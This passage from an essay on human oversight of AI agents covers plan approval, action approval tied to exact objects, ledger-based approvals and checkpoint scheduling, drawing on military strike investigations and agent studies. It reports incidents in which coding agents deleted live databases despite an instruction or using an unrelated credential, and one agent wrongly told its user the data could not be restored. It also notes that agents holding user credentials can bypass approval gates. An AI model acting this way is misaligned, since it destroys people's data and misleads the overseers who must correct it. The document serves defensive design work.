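McKenzie disputed part of this. He maintained that ISIS-K was using the compound, because rockets were launched at the airport from there the next day. According to Khan, the investigation put the rocket attack about 200 metres from the compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The intelligence may have been roughly right about the area and the type of car, but the team followed the wrong car.

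McKenzie also stressed that this was "not a rushed strike", since the team had spent eight hours comparing the car's movements with the intelligence. But watching for longer helps only if the team sees things that distinguish an attacker from an innocent driver. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the driver is an attacker after *n* observations:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

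Each L is the probability of the observation if he is an attacker, divided by its probability if he is innocent. The formula assumes that the observations are otherwise independent. Suppose the team starts with a 10% chance that he is an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees five things like the bag and the detours. If each is 1.2 times as likely for an attacker as for an innocent man, the chance rises to 22%. If the team treats each as three times as likely, it rises to 96%. These numbers are invented. People all over Kabul carry bags and give colleagues lifts, so the true ratios were probably close to 1, and eight hours of such observations should have added little to the original suspicion.

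At 4:51 p.m., Ahmadi backed the car into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. The team fired two minutes later because the car was stationary and they thought the walls would protect people in the street. One interviewee told investigators that staff by then had new intelligence that the attack had been postponed until the next day, but they worried about losing the car. The team could have kept following it, and the new intelligence made waiting less risky. Someone reviewing the plan could have asked what the team would risk by watching the car for another hour.

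The team also made an error about who was in the courtyard, reporting two adult men. The inspector general of the Air Force, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, though he called this "100 percent not obvious" in remarks quoted in The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. He told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch, according to Just Security. A CIA drone also saw children, but the warning didn't reach the team in time. Approving the plan earlier in the day couldn't have caught this error, because the children were not yet there. The earlier misreading may still have contributed, since a team that thinks it is watching people prepare an attack has less reason to look for a family coming out to greet someone.

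### A person assigned to disagree

Said's review was separate from Central Command's investigation. He interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His report is classified, but a public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war.

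Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and to interpret new information to fit it. Said told reporters that once the team thought Ahmadi was suspicious, they interpreted everything he did in light of that suspicion, which "starts to build on itself" (quoted in The Hill). Investigators who know that a strike was a mistake can easily find bias in the decisions that led to it, but the diagnosis here is fairly well supported because the record shows how the team interpreted one ordinary event after another.

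Similar misreadings appear in other cases, although Said cautioned against generalising from Kabul. Airwars (2023) compared the released pages with military records from Iraq and Syria. In Ramadi in 2015, staff watching a video saw a person dragging "an unknown heavy object", which turned out to be a child.

Said made three recommendations. Strike teams should have procedures to reduce confirmation bias. They should also share information better during an operation, which addresses failures such as the CIA's late warning. Finally, the military should review how it checks for civilians before a strike, which addresses the failure to see the children. According to Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), Said concluded that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

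To counter confirmation bias, Said proposed a "red team", one or more people in the strike cell whose job is to question the prevailing interpretation. He gave the example of somebody pointing out that what the team takes as confirmation "could also be very benign".

To be useful, this person has to test a specific alternative explanation rather than just express general doubt. In Kabul, they could have proposed that the driver was a man on an ordinary working day, then looked for evidence that would distinguish him from an attacker. By McKenzie's timeline, the car spent over three and a half hours at one compound, in two visits. The strike team did not know that the compound contained the office of Nutrition & Education International. Finding out who worked there would have been far more informative than observing another bag or detour.

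This remedy warrants caution. The public summary cites no trial comparing strike cells with and without an assigned dissenter. Colleagues may stop listening to someone whose job is to object, especially if that person objects to everything. Dissent also takes time, and if the car really had carried a bomb, a delay could have led to deaths at the airport. A reasonable compromise is to require the dissenter to name the best alternative explanation and one quick check that could distinguish it from the main one. The approver then runs the check or records why there isn't time.

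The same approach works for agents. The dissenter can be a colleague or a second model with access to the sources. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) sends difficult specifications to a second model for criticism and says this improves the plan "surprisingly often", though this is only one person's impression.

### How agents present a plan

Plan approval is already a standard feature of many agents. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, an open-source research system from Microsoft. The user types a request, and the agent asks a question first if the request is unclear. It then writes a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, details and the name of the component that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes or request a new plan. The agent executes the plan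 only after the user accepts it.

Mozannar and colleagues expect this to help in several ways. The user can catch a misunderstanding before the agent spends hours on the wrong task, and can add knowledge the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells it. The user may also be better at planning, and a list of steps makes the work easier to follow.

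Coding agents use similar procedures. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) hands planning to a helper model that has no tools for changing files, so the helper can't start the work early. The user then approves the plan or sends it back with comments. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares a prototype planning feature for spreadsheets with those of Claude Code, Cursor and three other products. All six ask clarifying questions before planning, but only the prototype lets the user run part of a plan. This helps with review because the user can let the agent complete a few harmless steps and see the results before judging the rest.

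Developers mostly give practical reasons for checking plans. One in *How developers split roles* reviews the plan before the agent "does a ton of work", since a vague request can lead to a serious mistake. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several developers report that agents given vague plans misread goals and overlook constraints. Experienced developers also think about unwritten requirements, such as security and ease of maintenance. These accounts explain why people want to approve plans, but they don't measure whether approval prevents errors.

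### What happens when people review plans

The results of the best experiment are rather discouraging. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants worked on six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. One group of participants could edit the plan, another could intervene during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. All the tasks ran in a simulation, and participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

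The trust figures in the table come from the two groups that couldn't edit plans. The last two columns compare groups that left execution entirely to the agent and differed only in whether people could edit the plan.

| Task | Original plan's quality (out of 5) | Participants who trusted the unedited plan | Average quality after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
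|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 80–89% | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79–89% | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90–97% | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5 | 84–87% | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of participants trusted the plans, whether the plans were flawed or correct, so their trust did not indicate which plans were good. Letting people edit the plans did not significantly improve this. One participant said they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

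Editing helped with the currency task. The original plan combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Some participants noticed and split the step, but most did not. In the other tasks, editing tended to leave the plans slightly worse or no better. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Apart from the improvement in the currency task and the decline in the alarm task, most differences in the final results are too small to be reliable. Editing also increased mental effort and made participants less confident in the plan.

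Even with a top-rated plan, the agent failed in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it entered a wrong detail or didn't produce a valid action. In the trip task, the plan was right, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people intervene during execution raised success from 6% to 23%. He et al. conclude that intervening during execution helps more consistently than editing the plan.

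Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to current agents. It used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models people use now. The rule of one action per step is specific to this system, and a real user has no reason to know it. All the flawed plans were in the tasks participants considered risky, which makes it hard to separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Participants had little at stake, and someone spending their own money might read more carefully. Participants also couldn't change the plan once execution had begun. Better models write fewer bad plans, but a mistake in a well-written plan may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely find mistakes have less reason to look for them.

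Mozannar and colleagues removed the user and turned off plan approval for the main performance tests of Magentic-UI, so the results measure what the agent can do alone and can't settle the question. With GPT-4o, the system completed 72.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites.

These results support plan approval when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't or has a real choice to make, but give little support for asking an uninformed user whether a plan looks right. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, or having the agent simulate the whole plan before a person reviews it. Either would have exposed the missing currency transaction. Reviewers could also write down two or three requirements before they see the plan, so that its tidy structure doesn't determine what they look for.

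### A plan sheet that shows the assumptions

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects. The plans most often contained the steps, the files to change and the tests to run. The study recommends these as the minimum for a usable plan. That minimum makes sense for instructing an agent, but a person deciding whether to approve the plan also needs to know what the agent assumed and which alternatives it considered.

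Imagine a housing association that asks an agent to warn tenants about a water shut-off on 14 January 2027. A step such as "text the affected tenants" sounds harmless, but it assumes that the agent knows who is affected. A better plan sheet makes that assumption visible:

| Entry | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Every household that will lose water hears by 8 January, in time to store some |
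| Reading of the evidence | The contractor's email names buildings A, B and C, so only those will lose water |
| Best alternative reading | The email names the buildings where plumbers will work, and building D is on the same pipe |
| Check that would settle it | Ask the contractor which buildings will lose water |
| Other key assumptions | The tenant register is current; 181 of the 212 households have a mobile number |
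| Steps | Write the message, text 181 households, post letters to the other 31, and give the caretaker a list of failed deliveries |
| Rejected options | Letters to everyone, which are slower and cost €254 instead of about €52; notices in the stairwells, which some tenants won't see |
| Irreversible steps | Sending the texts and posting the letters |
| Limits | €75 in total; tenants in buildings A to C only; the association's current text-message provider |

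An evidence check could confirm that the email is genuine and recent without showing whether the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. The reviewer can ask the contractor about building D before anyone sends a message. They may also know that a tenant in building B needs running water for home dialysis. A text isn't enough for that household, and somebody should phone to arrange treatment elsewhere or change the date of the work.

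The sheet should list only the decisive assumptions. An agent can fill in the "alternative reading" with something easy to dismiss, so the reviewer should send the sheet back if the alternative doesn't explain the same evidence or if the check couldn't distinguish between the two readings.

### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

Plans change once work begins, because websites fail, prices change and the agent learns new information. The agent would hardly get anything done if it needed approval for every change, but with no further approval it could soon be following a plan that nobody approved. A workable rule is that the agent must ask again whenever a change could reasonably have altered the approver's decision.

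The agent needs fresh approval if the goal changes, a key assumption fails, or the reason for rejecting another option no longer holds. It also has to ask before it affects new people or records, uses new permissions, exceeds a limit, adds an irreversible step, or drops a safeguard that was supposed to come before one. Otherwise, it can change the order or method of the remaining work without asking.

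| Change to the water notice | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the texts in batches of 50 | No | The recipients, message and cost stay the same |
| The contractor says building D will also lose water | Yes | A key assumption has failed, and more people need the message |
| Fifteen texts fail, so the agent posts letters instead | No | The total is about €70, and the plan already includes letters |
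| Thirty texts fail | Yes | Letters would bring the total to about €88, above the limit |
| The agent wants to use another text-message provider | Yes | A new company would receive the tenants' phone numbers |
| The agent wants to send the texts before the contractor replies | Yes | It would skip a check that comes before an irreversible step |

The agent shouldn't be the only judge of whether a change is large enough to need new approval. In Magentic-UI, the model in charge regularly checks whether the plan still works, and the user must approve any new plan. The terminal coding agent can also plan again after a failed test or a change in scope. But if the model doesn't detect that the situation has changed, it won't make a new plan. Ordinary software can check spending, recipients and permissions against the approved sheet and stop the agent if they don't match. Assumptions are harder to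 monitor, so each one needs its own check, such as requiring a reply from the contractor before the agent can send anything.

The software should compare each revised plan with the last plan a person approved. If it compares each revision only with the one before it, ten small changes can add up to a different plan without any of them triggering a review. While the agent waits for approval, it can continue with reversible steps that the change doesn't affect.

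The approver then needs to see what has changed and what the agent has already done. If 120 of the 181 texts have gone out when the contractor mentions building D, adding D's households to the list may not be enough, because tenants there may have heard from neighbours that only A, B and C will lose water. The revised message would have to correct that.

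## Approving the act

An approved plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. The agent may pick the wrong server from a list or add a zero to a payment, or somebody may have started using a server since its deletion was approved. Action approval is the last chance to catch such problems. It works when the problem is visible in the request. A reviewer who expects the agent to delete a test server will probably notice if the request names the payroll server.

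A reviewer usually can't see a false premise at this stage. The crew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade hit the building specified in their orders, so checking the target against the orders just before the attack would not have revealed the mistake.

In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, a US commander asked for an attack on one building, but the aircrew fired on another. A final check could have caught the error, and several people had the information needed to do that check.

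### The hospital in Kunduz

By the end of September 2015, the Taliban held most of Kunduz. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran a trauma hospital there, and on 29 September it sent the hospital's coordinates to several US and NATO recipients. US special forces fought in the city alongside Afghan troops for most of the following days. On the evening of 2 October, the Afghans asked for air support as they prepared to clear a former headquarters of their intelligence service, which they believed insurgents had occupied.

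General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, had three generals from outside his command investigate what followed. He presented their main findings that November in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015). US Central Command (CENTCOM) published a redacted version of the investigation the next April.

The aircraft was an AC-130, a gunship that circles its target. It took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data that would have shown the hospital. During the flight its electronics failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange email. Near Kunduz the crew thought somebody had fired a missile at them, so they moved about eight miles away, where some of the targeting systems were less accurate.

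The controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates for the intelligence headquarters. The aircraft was away from its normal orbit, and from that distance its system placed the coordinates in an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for a large building nearby that fitted the description they had heard, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the system lined up with the right building, but the crew trusted the description over the coordinates. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

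The ground commander couldn't see either building. Through his controller, he asked the crew to attack, although the investigation found that he lacked the authority to direct an attack in those circumstances. One minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates as the target. Staff there knew those coordinates and had access to the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. They also believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection.

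The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19, but it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital, and the message had to pass through several levels of command. The summary says the ground commander eventually understood and halted the attack at about 2:38, whereas Campbell says commanders realised the mistake at 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. On either account, roughly three-fifths of the attack came after the first call.

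The investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

The no-strike list in Kunduz was right, unlike the list of protected sites in Belgrade. The Washington Times (2016) reports that planners had several ways to add it to their plan for retaking the city but never did. An operations officer remembered seeing a sheet of paper with the hospital's coordinates at least two days before the attack. A reviewer of that plan could have asked for the list while there was still plenty of time to load it.

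### Tie the approval to an exact object

Everyone involved in the Kunduz attack was discussing a large building near a field, and two buildings fitted that description. An approval should therefore include a unique identifier for its object, and software should compare that identifier with whatever the machine is about to act on. In Kunduz, software would have compared the controller's coordinates with the point the crew was about to hit. The two were about 400 metres apart, so the comparison would have exposed the error even if nobody had put the hospital on a no-strike list.

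Agents often describe objects loosely too. Suppose the payroll team has moved off Atlas, the server from the earlier example, and the company has approved its deletion. "Delete the old website server" could refer to several machines. "Delete server 4471, named Atlas, in the production system, last connection four minutes ago" refers to one, and it gives the reviewer a reason to stop, since nobody should still be connecting to a retired server. Software can check the server number against the approved plan, leaving the reviewer to notice the recent connection.

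### Check it by machine against a list

Staff at Bagram had about a minute to notice that one set of coordinates matched an entry in a database. A computer can make that comparison almost instantly. According to Campbell's statement, one of the failures that contributed to the attack was the lack of a single system for vetting proposed targets against the no-strike list.

The comparison has to use the location the weapon will hit, which may differ from the location in the request. If the crew had passed on the coordinates they received from the ground, even a perfect lookup would have found no hospital there. The comparison also has to measure distance rather than look for an exact match, because a hospital covers more than one point and every position has some error. For an agent, the software should check the identifier in the actual command and anything else the act would destroy, such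 as the files inside a folder or the backups stored on a disk.

If the list is missing, the safest rule is to stop. The AC-130's crew had no list and continued. Troops under fire may be unable to accept that rule, but an agent that deletes old servers can nearly always wait. The US military chose to make a missing list less likely. According to CENTCOM (2016), aircraft systems now have the no-strike database loaded before take-off, so they depend less on later messages.

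If an agent has dangerous tools, it is safer to list the few objects it may touch than to list the forbidden ones. An object that someone forgets to list is then off limits, whereas a list of forbidden objects would leave it unprotected.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests more elaborate machine checks on agents that handle airline bookings for simulated customers. Before the agent changes a booking, ordinary code compares the change with the customer's records. A small model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. If the checks find a problem, the agent receives feedback and tries again. In a single run of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded on 50% without checks, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Telling the agent to reconsider every change, without checking anything, left the rate at 50%. With gpt-oss-120b,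 a simple instruction to reconsider helped as much as the full system, so the value of the checks depends on the agent's model.

After two rejections, this system lets the next attempt through unchecked. That keeps a customer conversation moving, but it would be a poor rule for deletions. The checks also missed 42 of 101 wrong changes in a development set, because the questions covered the airline's policy and the mistakes concerned what the customer wanted. For example, an agent can cancel a booking that the policy allows it to cancel when the customer meant a different one.

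### Keep a working way to stop

MSF staff knew within minutes that their hospital was under attack, and they had telephone numbers to call, but they had no quick way to reach the person who could halt the aircraft. US forces later gave MSF's leadership details for contacting their command centre directly.

A company that runs agents needs the same route. A customer who receives a strange message should be able to reach someone who can find out which agent sent it and stop that agent, for example by cancelling its access to the email system. The company should rehearse this and time it. An agent that sends 6,000 emails at 20 a second finishes in five minutes, so a stop that takes ten minutes is too late. The agent could instead send the first 100 and wait an hour, which gives recipients time to complain before the other 5,900 go out.

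Some acts finish too quickly to be stopped. Deleting a database can take seconds, so the protection has to come before the command runs or from a delay built into it.

### Guarded Commits

An agent may change something after a reviewer has approved the right object. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the approval lapse when that happens. Many systems record an approval only as a click or a log entry such as "Alice approved", which doesn't specify which version of a file Alice saw or which rules she approved it under.

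Their main example is an agent that wants to merge a code change into a company's main program. The procedure has five steps.

1. At the start, a program called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval rules that will apply. It also notes the current end of the ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter.
2. A validator examines the planned steps and every route through them. Each route to the irreversible act must pass through a suitable approval, such as one from a reviewer with the right qualifications.
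3. The reviewer receives a fixed snapshot of the evidence, including the code change, the test results and the relevant policies, and then approves, edits or rejects the change.
4. The system adds the decision to the ledger with the reviewer's identity, the snapshot, the version of the rules and a hash of the change. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and altering a single character of the file produces a different one.
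5. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential that can merge the code. It compares the ledger entry with what is about to happen, and merges only if the run followed an approved route, the rules and ledger state are those fixed at the start, the hash matches, and any reused or automatic decision meets its own conditions.

If the reviewer approves the change at 15:00 and the agent adds a line at 15:05, the new hash doesn't match the approved one, so the adapter blocks the change and the agent has to request approval again. A reviewer who edits the change approves the edited version, and the ledger keeps the hashes of the original, the edited version and the edit itself.

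The fifth step depends on the agent having no other way to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where they can access the user's credentials. An agent with those credentials can merge the code without going through the adapter.

The design also protects against changes to the artifact better than against changes in the world. If a reviewer approves the deletion of server 4471 on Monday and payroll starts using it again on Tuesday, the deletion request hasn't changed, so its hash still matches. None of the adapter's conditions requires it to check the server again. A designer who adopts Guarded Commits should have the adapter reread the decisive facts just before it acts and reject the request if they differ from the snapshot.

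### What the experiments tested

Bindschaedler and colleagues first gave the validator 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval, the wrong type of approval, or an approval that covered only some routes. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They then reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past decisions in three public collections. Wherever a collection had kept the approved text or code, the reconstructed hash matched the recorded one.

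They also used those past decisions to estimate how many reviews a system could skip. It could reuse an earlier decision when the new case was equivalent, or apply a rule that let certain low-risk cases through without review.

| Type of work | Past decisions | Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | Reviews skipped with rules added | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently, with rules added |
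|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
| Publishing translated Wikipedia text | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule applied) | About 38% |

The code rule let through changes that affected only documentation, and it seems fairly safe. The translation rule let through short passages that passed checks on terminology and structure. In about 63% of the extra reviews it skipped, people had decided differently. The reasons are mostly unknown. A keyword search of the disagreements in all the skipped translation reviews classified only about 14% of them, mainly as smoothed sentences or moved phrases. The reviewers' decisions weren't necessarily better, and some of their edits may have been matters of taste. Still, the rule clearly didn't check for things that reviewers cared about,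 and the ledger made it possible to trace the disagreements to it.

The experiments show that keeping the records is feasible and that the validator's logic works on the faults its designers thought of. They did not include a live agent trying to get past the adapter or a comparison with an ordinary approval system. The public collections contained no proof of reviewers' credentials, so Bindschaedler and colleagues invented some to test that part. An approval can also satisfy every condition and still be wrong. If the snapshot contains a false fact, Guarded Commits will preserve the reviewer's approval of it.

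### How often a person stands before the act

Many published workflows have no human approval step. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for connecting language models to services such as email, databases and chat with little code. In each template, they traced up to six steps from every language model to see whether its output could reach an external service, and what came between the two.

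In 26.5% of the templates, the model's output could reach an external service with no detectable check in between. In another 41.8%, it first passed through workflow logic, such as a condition or a program that extracts fields from the text. Only 2.8% had a human checkpoint between the model and the service. Most of the rest had no path from the model to an external service, and 6.2% of all templates had no model that the method could trace. Excluding both groups, about 4% of the templates had a human checkpoint.

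Even that figure may overstate human control, because Tang and colleagues counted a template as human-controlled if any one path included a person, even if another path bypassed them. It may also understate it, because they looked for explicit signs of approval and could have missed informal ones. Many external actions are also harmless, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet. The templates are public examples, and companies may add approvals when they adapt them for real use. Still, the study shows that people who start from a public template will seldom find a checkpoint already in it.

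One template that sorts incoming email needs no approval step, because the model saves its replies as drafts and a person has to send them. Changing one step from "save draft" to "send" would remove that control without changing the model or its instructions.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked.

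Lemkin's instruction was a kind of action approval, but it existed only as text that the agent read, and nothing between the agent and the database enforced it. The database command was the last stage at which anyone could have prevented the deletion. A checkpoint there would have stopped the agent whatever it had concluded about the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed test data instead of live data.

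In April 2026, a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when a credential failed, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume belonged to the live system, and the deletion took seconds. It also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

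The agent made its error at the interpretation stage, when it assumed that the volume was used only for testing. An evidence check would have required a source for that assumption. Plan approval at the start of the task couldn't have caught the error, because the deletion wasn't in the plan. Action approval might have caught it if the request had shown that the volume held the live database and its backups. A request that read only "delete test volume" would have repeated the agent's mistake to the reviewer.

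The token mattered even more because it allowed deletions, though Crane said he had created it to manage web addresses. With a narrower token, Railway would have refused the command and nobody would have needed to review it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later said that the company had recovered the data from its own disaster backups. The agent had used an old route that skipped the company's usual delay before deletion, and Railway added the delay there too.

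Both accounts come mainly from the customers and the companies involved, all of whom had reputations to protect. The agents' later explanations are even weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an act without a reliable record of why it acted.

### A test for irreversible actions

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. The label can be hard to apply. Bindschaedler and colleagues call merging code irreversible in their main example, but later describe decisions about code changes as largely reversible. Both descriptions can be right, because a developer can undo a code change in a minute but can't take back emails the changed program has already sent.

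A designer can usually tell whether an act is reversible by asking whether anyone has restored the earlier state in a trial, whether the means of restoring it would survive the act, whether someone would notice the mistake in time, and whether the effects would stay where the organisation can reach them. If any answer is no or unknown, the designer should treat the act as irreversible.

PocketOS's backups failed on survival. The question about time is easy to get wrong, because an act is reversible only if

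time to notice + time to restore < time for which restoration stays possible

Suppose a company keeps deleted files for 30 days and can restore one in an hour. A mistaken deletion is reversible if the file's owner opens it every week, but if the owner needs it only for a quarterly report, up to three months can pass before anyone notices, and by then the file is gone.

| Act | How someone would undo it | What could prevent that | Treat it as |
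|---|---|---|---|
| Save an email as a draft | Delete the draft | Nothing | Reversible |
| Send the email | Send a correction | The recipient has already read it or acted on it | Irreversible |
| Delete a database with a separate, tested backup from last night | Restore the backup | Today's entries aren't in it | Reversible only if the company can afford to lose a day's entries |
| Merge a code change | Merge the old version back | The new version has already charged customers | Reversible until the program runs with real customers |
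| Pay a new supplier | Ask for the money back | The supplier refuses or has disappeared | Irreversible |

### Alternatives to approval

An act that fails the test doesn't always need a person's approval, because the designer can often change the act so that it passes. This also leaves the reviewer with one less request, which helps limit approval fatigue, the decline in review quality as requests multiply.

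The simplest change is to make the act reversible. The agent can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, or copy a record before changing it. The copy should be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach, or one mistaken command can destroy both the copy and the original.

A delay gives people time to object. The email system could hold each message for ten minutes, or the hosting company could keep a deleted volume for two days. The delay only helps if somebody who would recognise the mistake hears about the action in time. If the only notice goes to the agent's own log, which nobody reads, the delay just postpones the loss.

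Staging means carrying out the act first where it can do little harm. The agent can run a database change on a copy, or apply a price change to ten products before the other 5,000. This is a good way to expose mistakes in execution. It is less useful for catching a false premise, because a price change based on the wrong exchange rate will run smoothly on the ten products too.

Narrower permissions are the most dependable of these measures because they don't rely on anyone noticing a problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a token that expires quickly and works for only one act on one approved artifact. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that an agent's scope should grow only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, its failures are detected and recovery is safe. They suggest that a laboratory agent confined to a list of permitted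 procedures, with physical safety interlocks, may deserve more trust than an apparently less dangerous agent with unrestricted credentials. The drawback is that an agent with narrow permissions will get stuck more often, and a tired developer may respond by giving it a token that can do everything.

Action approval is worth a person's time for acts that remain irreversible after all this, such as publishing a statement or paying a new supplier. The designer also has to decide what happens when the approver doesn't reply. In one n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe, a model improves a draft and sends it to a reviewer through Slack or email. The workflow publishes the draft if the reviewer approves it and stops if the reviewer rejects it. If nobody answers, the request goes to a manager, and the draft stays unpublished in the meantime.

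## Setting the number and spacing of checkpoints

An agent that needs approval before each irreversible act may still take dozens of reversible steps in between, so the designer has to decide how often a person should check them. If checks are rare, an early mistake affects everything the agent does next, and the user has to find it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Frequent checks make the user spend most of their time approving correct steps, which they may stop reading.

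### How people repair an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that schedules checks for multi-step tasks. They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

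Most participants dealt with mistakes the same way. When the agent finished, they compared the final screen with what they had asked for (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix it (correction), then waited while the agent repeated the work from that step on (redo).

The exceptions were two people who knew the cooking game Overcooked well and went straight to the likely trouble spots, and two trials in which participants fixed the spreadsheet themselves. In five of the 40 trials, participants missed a mistake the agent had made.

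### The scheduling model

The model looks for the schedule that takes the least expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. If every step has the same chance of success and takes the same time, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = c + pʲ⁻ⁱ V(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − p) [(m − i)d + r + (j − m + 1)e + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first mistake could occur. Here *p* is the chance that the agent gets a step right, *c* the time to confirm the work at a checkpoint, *d* the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, *r* the time to explain the correction, and *e* the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(*x*) is the expected time to finish from step *x* with the best choice of later checks. The formula omits the agent's first pass through the steps because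 it takes equally long under any schedule.

Suppose the user has confirmed step 10, the next check comes after step 14, and the agent makes its first mistake at step 12. The user inspects steps 11 and 12, and the agent redoes steps 12 to 14. At 3 seconds per inspection and 10 seconds per redone step, that takes 36 seconds, plus the time to explain the correction. The schedule then resumes from step 11, the last correct one.

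To find the best schedule, the program starts at the last step, which always has a check, and works backwards, choosing the best next check from each earlier position. In the full model, each step can have its own success rate and times, so checks cluster around unreliable steps. In a simulated 16-step task, the program placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, but only at the end when it got 99% right.

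The model assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that errors carry forward, and that the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip ahead during diagnosis. It also assumes that the user notices every mistake at a checkpoint, and it treats all steps before a confirmed one as correct. That last assumption is risky if the agent picked up a false fact early. If a user confirms step 10 without noticing that the agent took a date from last year's programme, a user following the model would never go back to check the date.

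### The study of 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played Overcooked. Each person did every task twice with different content, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted errors early, midway or late in the task, and based them on real agent failures.

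With the model's schedule, tasks took 229 seconds on average instead of 265, or 13.54% less time. The time saved was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Users spent more total time confirming, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because there was less to review. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

Almost all of the benefit of intermediate checks came when errors occurred early. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues annotated tended to go wrong early, when these checks help most.

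Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most also said the checks didn't disrupt their work.

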